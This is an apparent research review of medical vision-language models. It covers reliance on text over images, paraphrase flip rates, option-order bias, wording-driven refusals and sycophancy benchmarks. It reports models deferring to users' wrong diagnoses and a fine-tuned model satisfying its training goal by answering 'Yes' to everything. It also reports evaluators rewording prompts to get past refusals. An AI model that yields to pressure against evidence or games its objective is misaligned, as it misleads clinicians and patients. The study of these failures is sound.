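*PSF-Med* (2026) describes the usual test, which replaces the image with one from a different patient and records whether the answer changes. This avoids using a blank image, which is an unusual input. The paper also includes a test with a white image, in which MedGemma 27B kept its original answer in 84 to 89% of cases, the highest rate among the models compared. A model that ignores the X-ray may also seem reassuringly consistent when a user rewords the question, because its answers have one less source of variation.

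The effect of swapping the image depends heavily on the questions. In *ModaLens* (2026), a swap changed 61.5% of answers on VQA-RAD and 48.4% on SLAKE, but only 6.8% on OmniMedVQA, even though all 427 swaps there changed the correct answer. Accuracy on OmniMedVQA fell from 57.9% to 45.7% when answers were scored against the new image. It fell by 65 points on questions about disease and barely changed on questions about anatomy, so an average can hide a severe failure on the questions that matter most to a patient.

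Zafar and colleagues replaced each image with a similar-looking one that had a different recorded answer. The swap lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the recorded answer appears to belong to the substitute's own question, and the original question may have had the same correct answer for both images.

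They then used such swaps to train a model called CORAL, starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It earned a reward of

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + 0.5 \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{answer changes when the image is swapped}]$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The second adds half a point if the model gives a different answer for the substitute image, even when neither answer is correct. A model that ignores the image therefore loses part of its reward.

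Accuracy with real images rose by 6.7 points, to 63.3%. The researchers also measured how often a model answered a question wrong with the real image but right when the image was cut into small squares and scrambled. This "visual hallucination rate" fell from 14% to 6%.

CORAL is more accurate than the original model, but the case that it relies on images more is weak when other measurements are considered. It kept its answer after scrambling in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for the original model, which Zafar and colleagues acknowledge is a worse result. A model that changes its answers less often has fewer chances to go from wrong to right, so this could account for part of the fall in the hallucination rate. CORAL also improved more without images (from 34.5% to 50.8%) than with them, and the benefit of having the image shrank from 22 points to 12.5. Three of the four test benchmarks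 had also supplied training material.

### Six fingers and one kidney

A model that has learned that people have two kidneys can give the correct number for most scans without using the image. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* tests for this with 100 images of unusual anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The questions are simple, such as how many fingers a hand has or which side of the chest the tip of the heart is on. A model that always gives the textbook answer will get the questions about the unusual images wrong.

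Across 25 models, average accuracy was 71% on typical anatomy and 28% on atypical anatomy. Three medical students with little radiology experience averaged 91% and 83%, so the unusual features were visible.

| Model | Typical anatomy | Atypical anatomy |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 91.2% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 40.0% |
| MedGemma 4B | 69.9% | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 26.0% |
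| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.9% | 25.0% |

Most models' errors were strongly biased towards normal anatomy. The models counted two kidneys in 96% of cases where a patient's kidneys had fused into one, and five digits in 74% of cases where a hand or foot had extra digits.

The researchers tried to fix this by changing the prompt. Warning the models that the image might show rare anatomy raised accuracy on atypical images by 4 to 14 points in seven of eight models and lowered it by 6 points in the eighth. They then gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick nine further prompts. Three only changed the wording. The other six asked the model to think step by step, to answer first and explain afterwards, to reconsider its first answer, to describe the image before answering, to reason in German, or to consider only what was "actually visible in the image" and ignore prior knowledge. None of the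 nine closed the gap. A larger reasoning budget didn't close it either, changing accuracy on atypical images by 1 to 4 points. When the models could answer "Unsure", they did so in about 3% of cases.

One prompt told the model that the image probably showed atypical anatomy, gave the answer that would follow, and asked for a different answer only if the image clearly called for one. With this prompt, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 44% to 95% on atypical images but fell from 80% to 42% on typical images, where the suggested answer was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy changed almost as much, while Llama 4 Maverick's changed far less. The prompt can't serve as a remedy because someone has to know the answer first. The result suggests that a mistaken remark in a referral letter could outweigh what a scan plainly shows.

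The source of the errors remains uncertain. In two open models, the image encoder often produced similar vectors for typical and atypical images of the same body part, so some of the detail may never reach the language model. But each vector was an average over the whole image, which could have hidden a small feature such as a sixth finger.

They also asked questions about clinical decisions for 70 of the images, and the pattern reversed. GPT-5 chose correctly for 89% of atypical images and 23% of typical ones. It tended to pick the more cautious option, such as calling another medical team, which was right when the anatomy was unusual. Its high score on atypical images therefore doesn't show that it recognised them as atypical.

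### How far the pessimistic reading goes

Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the Stanford mirage study "damning". In the study itself, Asadi and colleagues conclude more narrowly that current benchmarks often don't distinguish visual understanding from skilled inference without it. They don't claim that models never use images.

Their own data contain good evidence that images matter. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions, the three models scored between 39% and 52% with images, about twice the rate of random guessing among five options. The text alone can't easily explain those scores. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, however, GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4%, below chance. The text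 of those questions may point towards a wrong answer, and the images were apparently not enough to correct it.

Small models often become much less accurate without images. On the four-option medical questions in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 36.5%, and other small models lost between 7 and 20 points. Two of them dropped below chance, so they could make little use of the text.

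Whether newer models are better depends on the test. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it reported that the model gave confident answers about missing images 9% of the time on CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, compared with 86.7% for its earlier model o3. But GPT-5 had a mirage rate above 60% on Phantom-0, where the newest version of a model sometimes did worse than an older one. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini invented diagnoses in 18% of medical cases with the images left out, using assumptions based on the patient's demographics. This rate isn't directly comparable with those on Phantom-0, which counts any confident answer and not just invented diagnoses.

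A model can notice that an image is blank and still give a diagnosis. In *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026), a model remarked on the blank image in 35 of 60 cases but withheld a diagnosis in only four to six. How firmly it defended a diagnosis didn't indicate whether it had seen a real image.

Software can check the image before releasing an answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found mirage rates of 57 to 75% in 14 models and cut them to 7.5% with a separate CLIP encoder that measures how well the image matches the question. This check should catch a failed upload or a photograph of a cat. It probably can't catch a chest X-ray from the wrong patient, because that would match a question about lungs as well as the right X-ray would. It also doesn't test whether the model used the image.

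Training can also teach a model to decline to answer. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that ordinary training data contain no cases where the image is missing or mismatched, so models never learn how to handle them. After ten models were trained on such cases, their mirage rates fell from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. Mirages on blank images disappeared. Most of the remaining mirages involved a real image of the right type, but not the one the question was about. The trained models also declined to answer some questions about valid images.

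## How rewording a question changes the answer

Suppose two doctors ask MedGemma 4B about the same chest X-ray. One types "Is there pleural effusion?" and the other types "Is pleural fluid present?" In a case published by Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, the model answered yes to the first question and no to the second. The researchers also measured the margin between the two answers:

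$$m = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

For the same X-ray, the margin of "yes" over "no" fell from 8.75 to −0.625. If those are the only possible answers, the probability of "yes" fell from over 99.9% to about 35%.

### Six ways to ask about a disease

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared two general-purpose models, LLaVA and Gemma 3, with their medical counterparts, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma. The models had to detect brain tumours on MRI scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays, melanoma in close-up images of skin, and invasive ductal carcinoma (a breast cancer) in microscope images. Each task had 50 images with the disease and 50 without.

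The researchers worded each question in six ways and asked each version with and without the instruction "Answer in one word", which gave 19,200 responses. GPT-5.1 classified each response as correct, incorrect or refused. The models ran at temperature zero, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the pneumonia questions with the one-word instruction.

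| Wording | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A) Pneumonia B) No Pneumonia | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 |
| A) No Pneumonia B) Pneumonia | 52 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Is this image normal? | 56 | 70 | 55 | 50 |
| Is this image abnormal? | 51 | 68 | 50 | 50 |
| Does this image contain pneumonia? | 15 | 72 | 64 | 50 |
| The same, with a list of signs to consider | 41 | 76 | 55 | 50 |

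The six questions aren't exact synonyms, because an X-ray can be abnormal without showing pneumonia. In this test they should still lead to the same diagnosis, since the X-rays without pneumonia came from a group with no recorded findings.

### The order of the options

Reversing the two options raised MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia from 56% to 75%. The published F1 scores make it possible to work out what changed. F1 can be written as

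$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* is the number of cases the model correctly detects, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of missed cases. With pneumonia as option A, MedGemma made 44 errors and had an F1 of 21, which is possible only if it detected six of the 50 cases and raised no false alarms. With pneumonia as option B, it detected 25 cases, again with no false alarms.

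The same calculation for the other tasks shows how many of the 100 images MedGemma labelled as diseased.

| Task | Labelled diseased, disease as A | Labelled diseased, disease as B | Correct, disease as A | Correct, disease as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | About 50 | About 71 | 90% | 78% |
| Pneumonia | 6 | 25 | 56% | 75% |
| Skin cancer | 15 | 26 | 61% | 62% |
| Breast cancer | 0 | 30 | 50% | 52% |

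MedGemma chose the disease more often in all four tasks when the disease was option B. This led to a 19-point gain on pneumonia, where the model had been missing most cases, but it hurt performance on brain tumours, where false alarms rose from at most seven to at least 21. The pneumonia gain therefore doesn't mean that one option order helps the model read images better.

The effect also depends on the rest of the prompt. Without the one-word instruction, MedGemma detected 13 pneumonia cases with one order and 12 with the other. On the breast images, however, the gap widened, and MedGemma labelled two images as cancer with one order and 52 with the other.

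Other models favour other options. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that LLaVA-v1.5-13B picked the letter A nearly three times as often as it should have on hard general tasks, even when A was not listed first. Its choices were fairly balanced on easy tasks, so the bias seems to matter most when the model is uncertain.

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, found that shuffling the answer options changed most models' answers about mammograms. They also added filler options such as "Not Assessable", so their order may not be the only cause.

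### One answer for every image

LLaVA-Med was right about pneumonia exactly 50% of the time under each of the six wordings. Its F1 score was 0 for the two wordings that included answer options and 67 for the other four. A model would get these scores if it gave every X-ray the same diagnosis for a given wording.

If a model always answers "no pneumonia", it is right about the 50 X-rays without the disease and misses all 50 cases:

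$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{0 + 50}{100} = 50\%, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0}{2 \times 0 + 0 + 50} = 0$$

If it always answers "pneumonia", it detects all 50 cases and raises 50 false alarms:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{50 + 0}{100} = 50\%, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 50}{2 \times 50 + 50 + 0} \approx 67\%$$

No other pattern of answers fits these F1 scores. With 50 errors, F1 equals 2*TP* / (2*TP* + 50), where *TP* is the number of cases the model detects. As a percentage, this rounds to 0 only if the model detects no cases and to 67 only if it detects all of them. LLaVA-Med's diagnosis therefore depended on the wording, not the X-ray.

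Averaging hides this collapse. McLaughlin and colleagues report an average F1 of 44 for LLaVA-Med on pneumonia, which could be mistaken for the score of a weak but working classifier.

LLaVA-Med chose "No Pneumonia" whether it was option A or B, so a preference for one letter can't explain the collapse. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in other medical models. They could often identify a finding when all the options were positive, but did much worse when the options included its negation, such as "no pneumothorax". Several strong models chose the negation even though the finding was present. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably prevent this.

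Without the one-word instruction, LLaVA-Med also contradicted itself. For nearly every patient, it in effect answered "no" both when asked whether the X-ray was normal and when asked whether it was abnormal. Its answers to the first question implied that all 100 X-rays were abnormal, but it called only six abnormal in response to the second.

### Refusals caused by wording

Asking for a one-word answer greatly reduced refusals in three of the four models. The table averages McLaughlin and colleagues' detailed results over all four tasks and six wordings. Some of these averages differ by several points from the study's summary, where MedGemma was 68% correct with the one-word instruction and 36% correct without it.

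| Model | Correct, one word | Refused, one word | Correct, free answer | Refused, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 45% | 22% | 47% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 64% | 0% | 44% | 36% |
| LLaVA | 57% | 0% | 17% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Med | 52% | 0% | 47% | 11% |

Some individual results changed even more than the averages. When asked "Does this image contain pneumonia?" with the one-word instruction, MedGemma gave 72 correct answers and refused once. Without the instruction, it refused all 100 times. Adding a list of signs to consider stopped the refusals, but MedGemma then diagnosed pneumonia in about 89 of the 100 patients.

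Gemma did the opposite, refusing 84 times when told to answer that question in one word and never without that instruction. Without it, Gemma diagnosed pneumonia in every patient. A response counted as a refusal if GPT-5.1 couldn't assign it to a diagnosis, so some of Gemma's refusals may have been single words such as "possibly".

A plausible explanation for the other models is that a one-word answer leaves no room for a disclaimer or a suggestion to see a doctor. Asking for one word makes a model commit to an answer but gives it no new information about the image. On the breast images, MedGemma almost always gave a diagnosis when asked for one word, and it was right 51% of the time, so refusing would have been safer.

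MedGemma's refusals may have partly reflected how difficult each task was. Without the instruction to answer in one word, it refused 8% of the time on brain tumours, 27% on pneumonia, 53% on skin cancer and 55% on breast cancer. With the instruction, its accuracy fell in the same order, from 79% to 51%. Four tasks are too few to establish a connection, and a model that refuses all 100 X-rays under one wording clearly isn't judging each image separately.

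Evaluators sometimes reword a prompt to get past a refusal. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, when a model declined to give medical advice, the researchers added that the request was for a retrospective study by healthcare professionals and asked for a direct answer. This is reasonable in research, but patients probably wouldn't think to add that explanation, so the measured accuracy may not reflect the accuracy of the answers they get.

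Restricting the answer format can also change accuracy in frontier models. *Influence of structured output constraints on GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro* tested this on choosing radiology protocols, a language-model task that does not test image reading. A structured format lowered GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy from 76% to 53% and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 53% to 66%.

### What free descriptions recovered

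A model might detect signs of disease but fail to use them when answering a short question. To test this, McLaughlin and colleagues asked each model to describe the image in detail. GPT-5.1 then judged from the description alone whether the disease was present.

Rewording the question raised Gemma's F1 score from 54 to 65 on pneumonia and from 42 to 65 on skin cancer. MedGemma's score rose from 59 to 64 on pneumonia and from 83 to 84 on brain tumours. On breast cancer, all the models stayed near chance.

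The researchers conclude that descriptions recover part of a diagnostic signal that short questions suppress. For Gemma, much of the gain may come from eliminating refusals, which counted as errors in the original scores. On the skin images Gemma had originally diagnosed, its F1 was already 71. Those images may have been easier, so the comparison isn't exact, but it gives little reason to think the descriptions contained better information. A model that diagnosed cancer in every image would also score 67.

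The image encoder may lose relevant details before the language model starts to write. McLaughlin and colleagues measured how well image encoders separated diseased from healthy images, using a silhouette score that is near 1 for distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. The score averaged 0.10 for brain tumours and 0.026 for chest X-rays. A low score doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the relevant details.

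### How often answers flip

Testing six wordings can expose a problem but can't show how common it is. Sadanandan and Behzadan's *PSF-Med* contains 26,850 questions about chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, with 92,856 paraphrases. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and GPT-5-mini kept only those it judged would have the same yes or no answer as the original question for every possible X-ray. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with GPT-5-mini's decisions in 458 of 500 cases.

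The flip rate measures how often a model changes its answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. Let *M*(*q*) be the model's answer to question *q*, and *P*(*q*) the set of paraphrases of that question, all asked about the same image. Over *N* questions, the per-question flip rate is

$$F_{\text{question}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \mathbf{1}\big[M(p) \neq M(q) \text{ for at least one } p \in P(q)\big]$$

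The per-paraphrase flip rate is the share of all paraphrases that change the answer:

$$F_{\text{paraphrase}} = \frac{\sum_q \sum_{p \in P(q)} \mathbf{1}[M(p) \neq M(q)]}{\sum_q |P(q)|}$$

If one of a question's four paraphrases changes the answer, that question counts as 100% in the per-question rate and 25% in the per-paraphrase rate. The per-question rate is useful to a hospital that wants to know whether any reasonable wording would change the answer. The per-paraphrase rate is closer to the risk that a particular doctor's wording will change it.

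*PSF-Med* reports per-paraphrase flip rates from 3% to 37% across nine models, though its table lists ten. The lowest, 3.3%, belongs to a version of MedGemma that the researchers fine-tuned. Among the models as released, rates on the American X-rays range from 6.7% for MedGemma 4B to 36.8% for RadFM, an older radiology model. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku had rates of 19.3% and 22.8%, but the researchers tested them only on the 500 questions that had caused the most flips in other models.

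A small per-paraphrase rate can mean a much larger per-question rate. If each paraphrase has a 6.7% chance of changing the answer and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one flip among three paraphrases is

$$1 - (1 - 0.067)^3 \approx 0.19$$

Real flips aren't independent. Several paraphrases are likely to change the answer when the margin between yes and no is close to zero, and probably none will when it is large. The per-question rate would stay at 6.7% if flips always occurred together and rise to 20.1% if no two fell on the same question. Even for a single question, the chance of a flip also depends on the kind of paraphrase.

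An appendix to *PSF-Med* shows the effect of clustering for MedGemma 4B. The per-paraphrase rate there is 4.8%, which gives the following predictions if flips are independent:

| Paraphrases per question | Predicted per-question rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| 4 | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 18.2% |

This makes flip rates from different tests hard to compare, and the choice of questions also affects them. On X-rays from the same American collection, MedGemma 4B's per-question flip rate is 15.6% in *PSF-Med*, 14.6% in the researchers' fine-tuning study and 42.9% in a third study, which used 98 questions with five paraphrases each.

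### Which rewordings matter most

In *PSF-Med*, replacing a term with a synonym, such as "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung", changed the answer in 6 to 8% of cases. Changing the sentence structure changed the answer in 10 to 15%. Paraphrases that *PSF-Med* calls "negation-adjacent" had the largest effect, at 25 to 35%. The paper's examples of these include changing "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?"

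The last figure needs some caution because a doctor could reasonably answer those two questions differently if an X-ray was too blurred to show the finding. The paper's numbers for this group are also inconsistent. It reports that GPT-5-mini rejected 93.3% of the negation paraphrases and that 16,714 remained. That would require about 250,000 candidates, but the researchers generated at most six paraphrases per question, or about 161,000 in total.

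Extra details in a question can also lower accuracy. *Analyzing the Sensitivity of Vision Language Models in Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) added descriptions of colours, shapes and positions to 1,000 questions about everyday images. People could still answer these questions, but GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually did worse. These models are now old, and the study didn't include medical images.

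More recent frontier models seem to change their answers less than small open ones when a question is reworded. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal using four equivalent prompts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.76, GPT-5 0.75, MedGemma 0.65, MedGemma 1.5 0.42 and LLaVA 1.5 0.39. In a second experiment, where the prompts also contained unrelated earlier reports, Gemini and GPT-5 scored about 0.95, while LLaVA fell to 0.23.

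The prompts also included text from the patient's report. Gemini and GPT-5 were just as accurate with that text alone as with the text and X-ray together. Their answers may therefore have been stable because the models read the reports consistently, which would be weak evidence of how consistently they read X-rays.

### Consistent answers that don't depend on the image

Sadanandan and Behzadan, in *PSF-Med*, advise against judging a model by its flip rate alone, because a model that always says "yes" has a flip rate of zero. They compared three models on 2,499 American questions about whether a finding was present, then replaced the X-rays with blank images.

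| Model | Flip rate with X-ray | Answers unchanged with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 18.2% | 66.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% |

The 27B model flipped its answers to reworded questions about half as often as the 4B model, but it also kept far more of its answers when the X-ray was removed. Some of its consistency may therefore come from fixed associations between questions and answers. In a related breakdown, blank images raised the 4B model's flip rate to 44.3% and the 27B model's to only 15.2%, which suggests that the X-rays had been stabilising the 4B model's answers.

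CheXagent, another chest X-ray model, doesn't fit a simple trade-off. It changed its answers more often than the 4B model when questions were reworded, and it also kept more of its answers when the image was blank. On questions with verified labels, the 27B model scored 74.8% and the 4B model scored 71.2%.

The ranking of the two MedGemma models also depends on the set of questions. In the newer, filtered set, the 27B model's per-paraphrase rate on the American X-rays was 10.6%, compared with 6.7% for the other model. The blank-image comparison seems to come from an older set, because the filtered one has only 956 American questions of this type. The evidence that the 27B model relies heavily on text is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is more consistent.

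### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to rewrite every question before the model receives it. In *PSF-Med*, a program converted questions to the form "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" For example, "Big heart?" became a question about cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The researchers also tried suppressing one internal feature of MedGemma 4B. The table shows per-question flip rates on the American X-rays.

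| Method | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 15.6% | 78.2% |
| Standard wording | 12.4% | 77.6% |
| One internal feature suppressed | 10.8% | 76.9% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% |

Standard wording should have prevented more flips. At temperature zero, two paraphrases that the program converts to the same sentence should get the same answer, so any remaining flips must come from paraphrases that it failed to convert or converted differently. The program recognised only 14 findings and left 12% of questions unchanged, but 12% seems too few to account for most of the flips. Even if the program converted every paraphrase to the same sentence, the model might give the same wrong answer each time.

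The second remedy requires access to the model's internal activations. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Feature 3818 in layer 17 often changed when an answer flipped. Removing that change reversed the flip in 23 of 158 cases. Suppressing the feature for all questions added about 2% to the running time.

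It isn't clear what the feature represents. *PSF-Med* describes it as responding to formal language and reports low activation, between 0 and 50, for "Does this show X?" In their fine-tuning study, Sadanandan and Behzadan report an activation of 296 for the same wording about a pneumothorax and conclude that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. Neither account easily explains the pleural effusion case, where both questions are formal and ask about presence, yet the feature's activation rose from 0 to 268.

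*PSF-Med* also wrongly states that MedGemma 4B is built on Gemma 2 and that the autoencoder was made for Gemma 2. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report*, MedGemma is built on Gemma 3. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained the autoencoders in *Gemma Scope 2* on Gemma 3 models too, and Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page confirms this for the release that *PSF-Med* used. The autoencoder therefore matches the model, and the error doesn't undermine the experiment.

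The third remedy is fine-tuning. In their fine-tuning study, Sadanandan and Behzadan first trained MedGemma 4B only to give the same answer to each pair of paraphrases. It learned to answer "Yes" to everything, which satisfied the training goal and reduced accuracy to chance. They then added a second goal, giving the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

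The first term penalises differences in the yes and no probabilities between the two wordings, and the second penalises a low probability for the correct answer. With λ set to 1 and training limited to added parameters equal to about 0.1% of the model, the flip rate on 158 questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. On a balanced set of Spanish X-rays, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose by three points.

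Fine-tuning can cause a problem that neither measure reveals. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested two fine-tuned versions of MedGemma on 98 questions with and without the X-rays. They classed an answer as "Dangerous" if it stayed the same across all paraphrases and when the X-ray was removed.

| Version of MedGemma 4B | Flip rate | "Dangerous" answers | All answers unchanged without the X-ray |
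|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.9% | 25.5% | 55.1% |
| Five layers fine-tuned | 20.4% | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| All 34 layers fine-tuned | 4.1% | 78.6% | 80.6% |

The "Dangerous" share exaggerates the change because an answer that already ignored the X-ray enters this group once it becomes consistent. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, avoids this problem and still rises by 25 points. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the model's answers depend less on both the wording and the X-ray.

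LLaVA-Rad, another radiology model, shows that a low flip rate can be misleading. On a set of Spanish questions, it had a flip rate of only 1.5% and an accuracy of 82.6%. But "yes" was the correct answer to 81% of the questions, and 98.5% of the model's answers stayed the same both when the question was reworded and when the X-ray was removed.

Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest rewarding consistent answers during training only when they differ from the answer the model gives without the X-ray. This would discourage a model from ignoring the X-ray, but it would also withhold the reward when the text and the X-ray both support the correct answer.

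## Hints, second opinions and user pressure in the prompt

A doctor who asks about an X-ray usually adds information to the question, perhaps that the patient has heart failure, that a colleague saw no fluid, or that another program rated an effusion unlikely. Such information should sometimes change the model's answer, whereas merely rewording the question should not. But the model receives both reliable histories and mistaken opinions as text, and often nothing in that text shows which to trust.

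### Explanations and a classifier's verdict

Guo and Terzopoulos (2024), in *Prompting Medical Large Vision-Language Models to Diagnose Pathologies by Visual Question Answering*, tried to improve LLaVA-Med's answers about chest X-rays without further training. They first added an explanation of the disease to the prompt. For pleural effusion, the explanation listed signs such as a blunted corner of the lung.

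They then added a small image classifier's predictions to the prompt, but only when these were negative. They had tuned the classifier to make its negative predictions reliable. The prompt stated that "another agent" thought the disease unlikely, with a probability such as 0.1. The researchers chose the number by hand and avoided zero so that LLaVA-Med wouldn't rely too heavily on the classifier.

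These additions raised F1 by up to 27 points. The table shows the results for pleural effusion on 668 CheXpert X-rays. The counts for the plain question are calculated from the published percentages.

| Prompt | Effusions detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 548) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 59 | About 206 | 30.7 |
| With explanation | 108 | 495 | 29.9 |
| With explanation and classifier | 102 | 304 | 38.8 |

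The explanation mostly made LLaVA-Med answer yes. The model reported fluid in 603 of the 668 patients, and always answering yes would have scored slightly higher (30.5). On a larger collection, the explanation raised F1 for effusion from 35.6 to 45.3, still below the 46.0 that always answering yes would have scored. The classifier did add useful information, since it removed 191 false alarms and lost only six detections.

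The classifier's errors did more harm for other diseases. LLaVA-Med detected 65 of 85 cases of pulmonary oedema (fluid inside the lungs) when given only the explanation, but 43 when also given the classifier's result. The classifier had probably missed the cases that LLaVA-Med no longer detected. False alarms fell from 410 to 88, so including the result may still be worthwhile. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces, detections fell from 34 of 35 to 12.

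LLaVA-Med is now an old model, but newer models are also vulnerable to incorrect hints. In 2026 tests by Wu and colleagues, incorrect boxes and image descriptions severely lowered the accuracy of step-by-step answers.

### When the record contradicts the X-ray

In their test with chest X-rays and text from patients' records, Restrepo and colleagues also swapped either the text or the X-ray for that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table shows how often the answer matched the original diagnosis.

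| Model | Matching text and X-ray | Text replaced | X-ray replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 79% | 26% | 74% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 72% |

High scores in the last column are a bad sign, because they mean that the models kept following the text after the X-ray had changed. A model that read only the text would be expected to score 17%, as Gemini did. If the text leads to the right answer 83% of the time, text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis leads to the wrong answer 83% of the time, leaving 17% correct.

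Relying on the text can be reasonable. With the X-ray alone, GPT-5 was right 67% of the time and Gemini 68%, so the record was normally the better guide. A careful doctor would point out that the X-ray and the record disagreed, but the test allowed only "normal" or "abnormal" as answers.

Irrelevant text did less harm to the frontier models. Adding five synthetic reports on unrelated examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 86% to 84%, Gemini's from 86% to 85%, and MedGemma 1.5's from 85% to 71%. This matters for software that automatically adds a patient's old reports to the prompt.

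*Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) found that merely mentioning brain imaging in the prompt shifted the predictions of 12 open models. Adding the patient's MRI sometimes improved results further, but an unrelated image often worked about as well.

### How researchers build pressure into a prompt

Sycophancy means giving way to the user's stated opinion against the evidence. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 2,122 multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, adding a sentence that favoured a wrong option. These sentences came from 90 templates imitating patients, doctors and students. The patients cite a website, a friend's diagnosis or a famous hospital. The doctors cite long experience, recent cases or their colleagues' agreement, and the students cite a textbook, a senior doctor or a remembered case. The researchers kept only templates that had misled models in trials,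 so the results show the effect of pressure already known to work.

| Model | Accuracy without pressure | Chose the user's wrong option | Changed its answer | Chose the wrong option despite a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med v1.5 | 32.8% | 98.8% | 70.7% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 48.1% | 38.5% | 26.1% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 57.8% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
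| GPT-4.1 | 66.3% | 59.2% | 50.6% | 35.4% |

The second column of percentages is the benchmark's official sycophancy rate. It includes questions where the model would have chosen the same wrong option without the added sentence, which inflates the rate for weak models such as LLaVA-Med. The share of changed answers better reflects the sentence's effect. All these models are now old.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models are especially vulnerable to authority, including a doctor's confidence in their own experience. The results for individual models do not all fit this conclusion. GPT-4.1 chose the wrong option 67% of the time when the user cited a senior doctor or a textbook, and 49% when the user cited a friend. A radiologist who claimed 15 years of experience had almost the same effect as the friend, at 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the wrong option most often in response to a consensus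 of doctors (55%) and least often in response to a remembered case (36%).

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, applied pressure after the model had answered correctly. Their seven messages include a rebuke from an expert, doubts from a senior consultant, disagreement from most colleagues, an anxious family's hope for a milder diagnosis, and a warning that the image may be of poor quality. Only the message they call "mimicry" names a wrong option, while the others give the model a reason to reconsider.

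On average, the 16 models changed 60% of their correct answers after the rebuke and 54% after mimicry, with the other messages in between, so the kind of pressure made little difference overall. It mattered more for GPT-4o, which changed 60% of its answers after the rebuke and 27% to 38% after the other messages.

The average rates were 44% for commercial models, 53% for general open models and 71% for medical models. Xu and colleagues call this a "specialization paradox" and argue that medical training makes models more sycophantic. There are several reasons to doubt this:

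- Any changed answer counts as sycophancy. A model that picked one of the four letters at random would change 75% of its correct answers. The medical model MedDR averaged 75.1%, and its rate stayed between 74% and 76% under every kind of pressure. That looks more like guessing than deference.
- Closely related models don't show a consistent difference. MedGemma 4B changed 68% of its answers and the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B changed 63%, but LLaVA-Med changed 64% and LLaVA-7B changed 68%.
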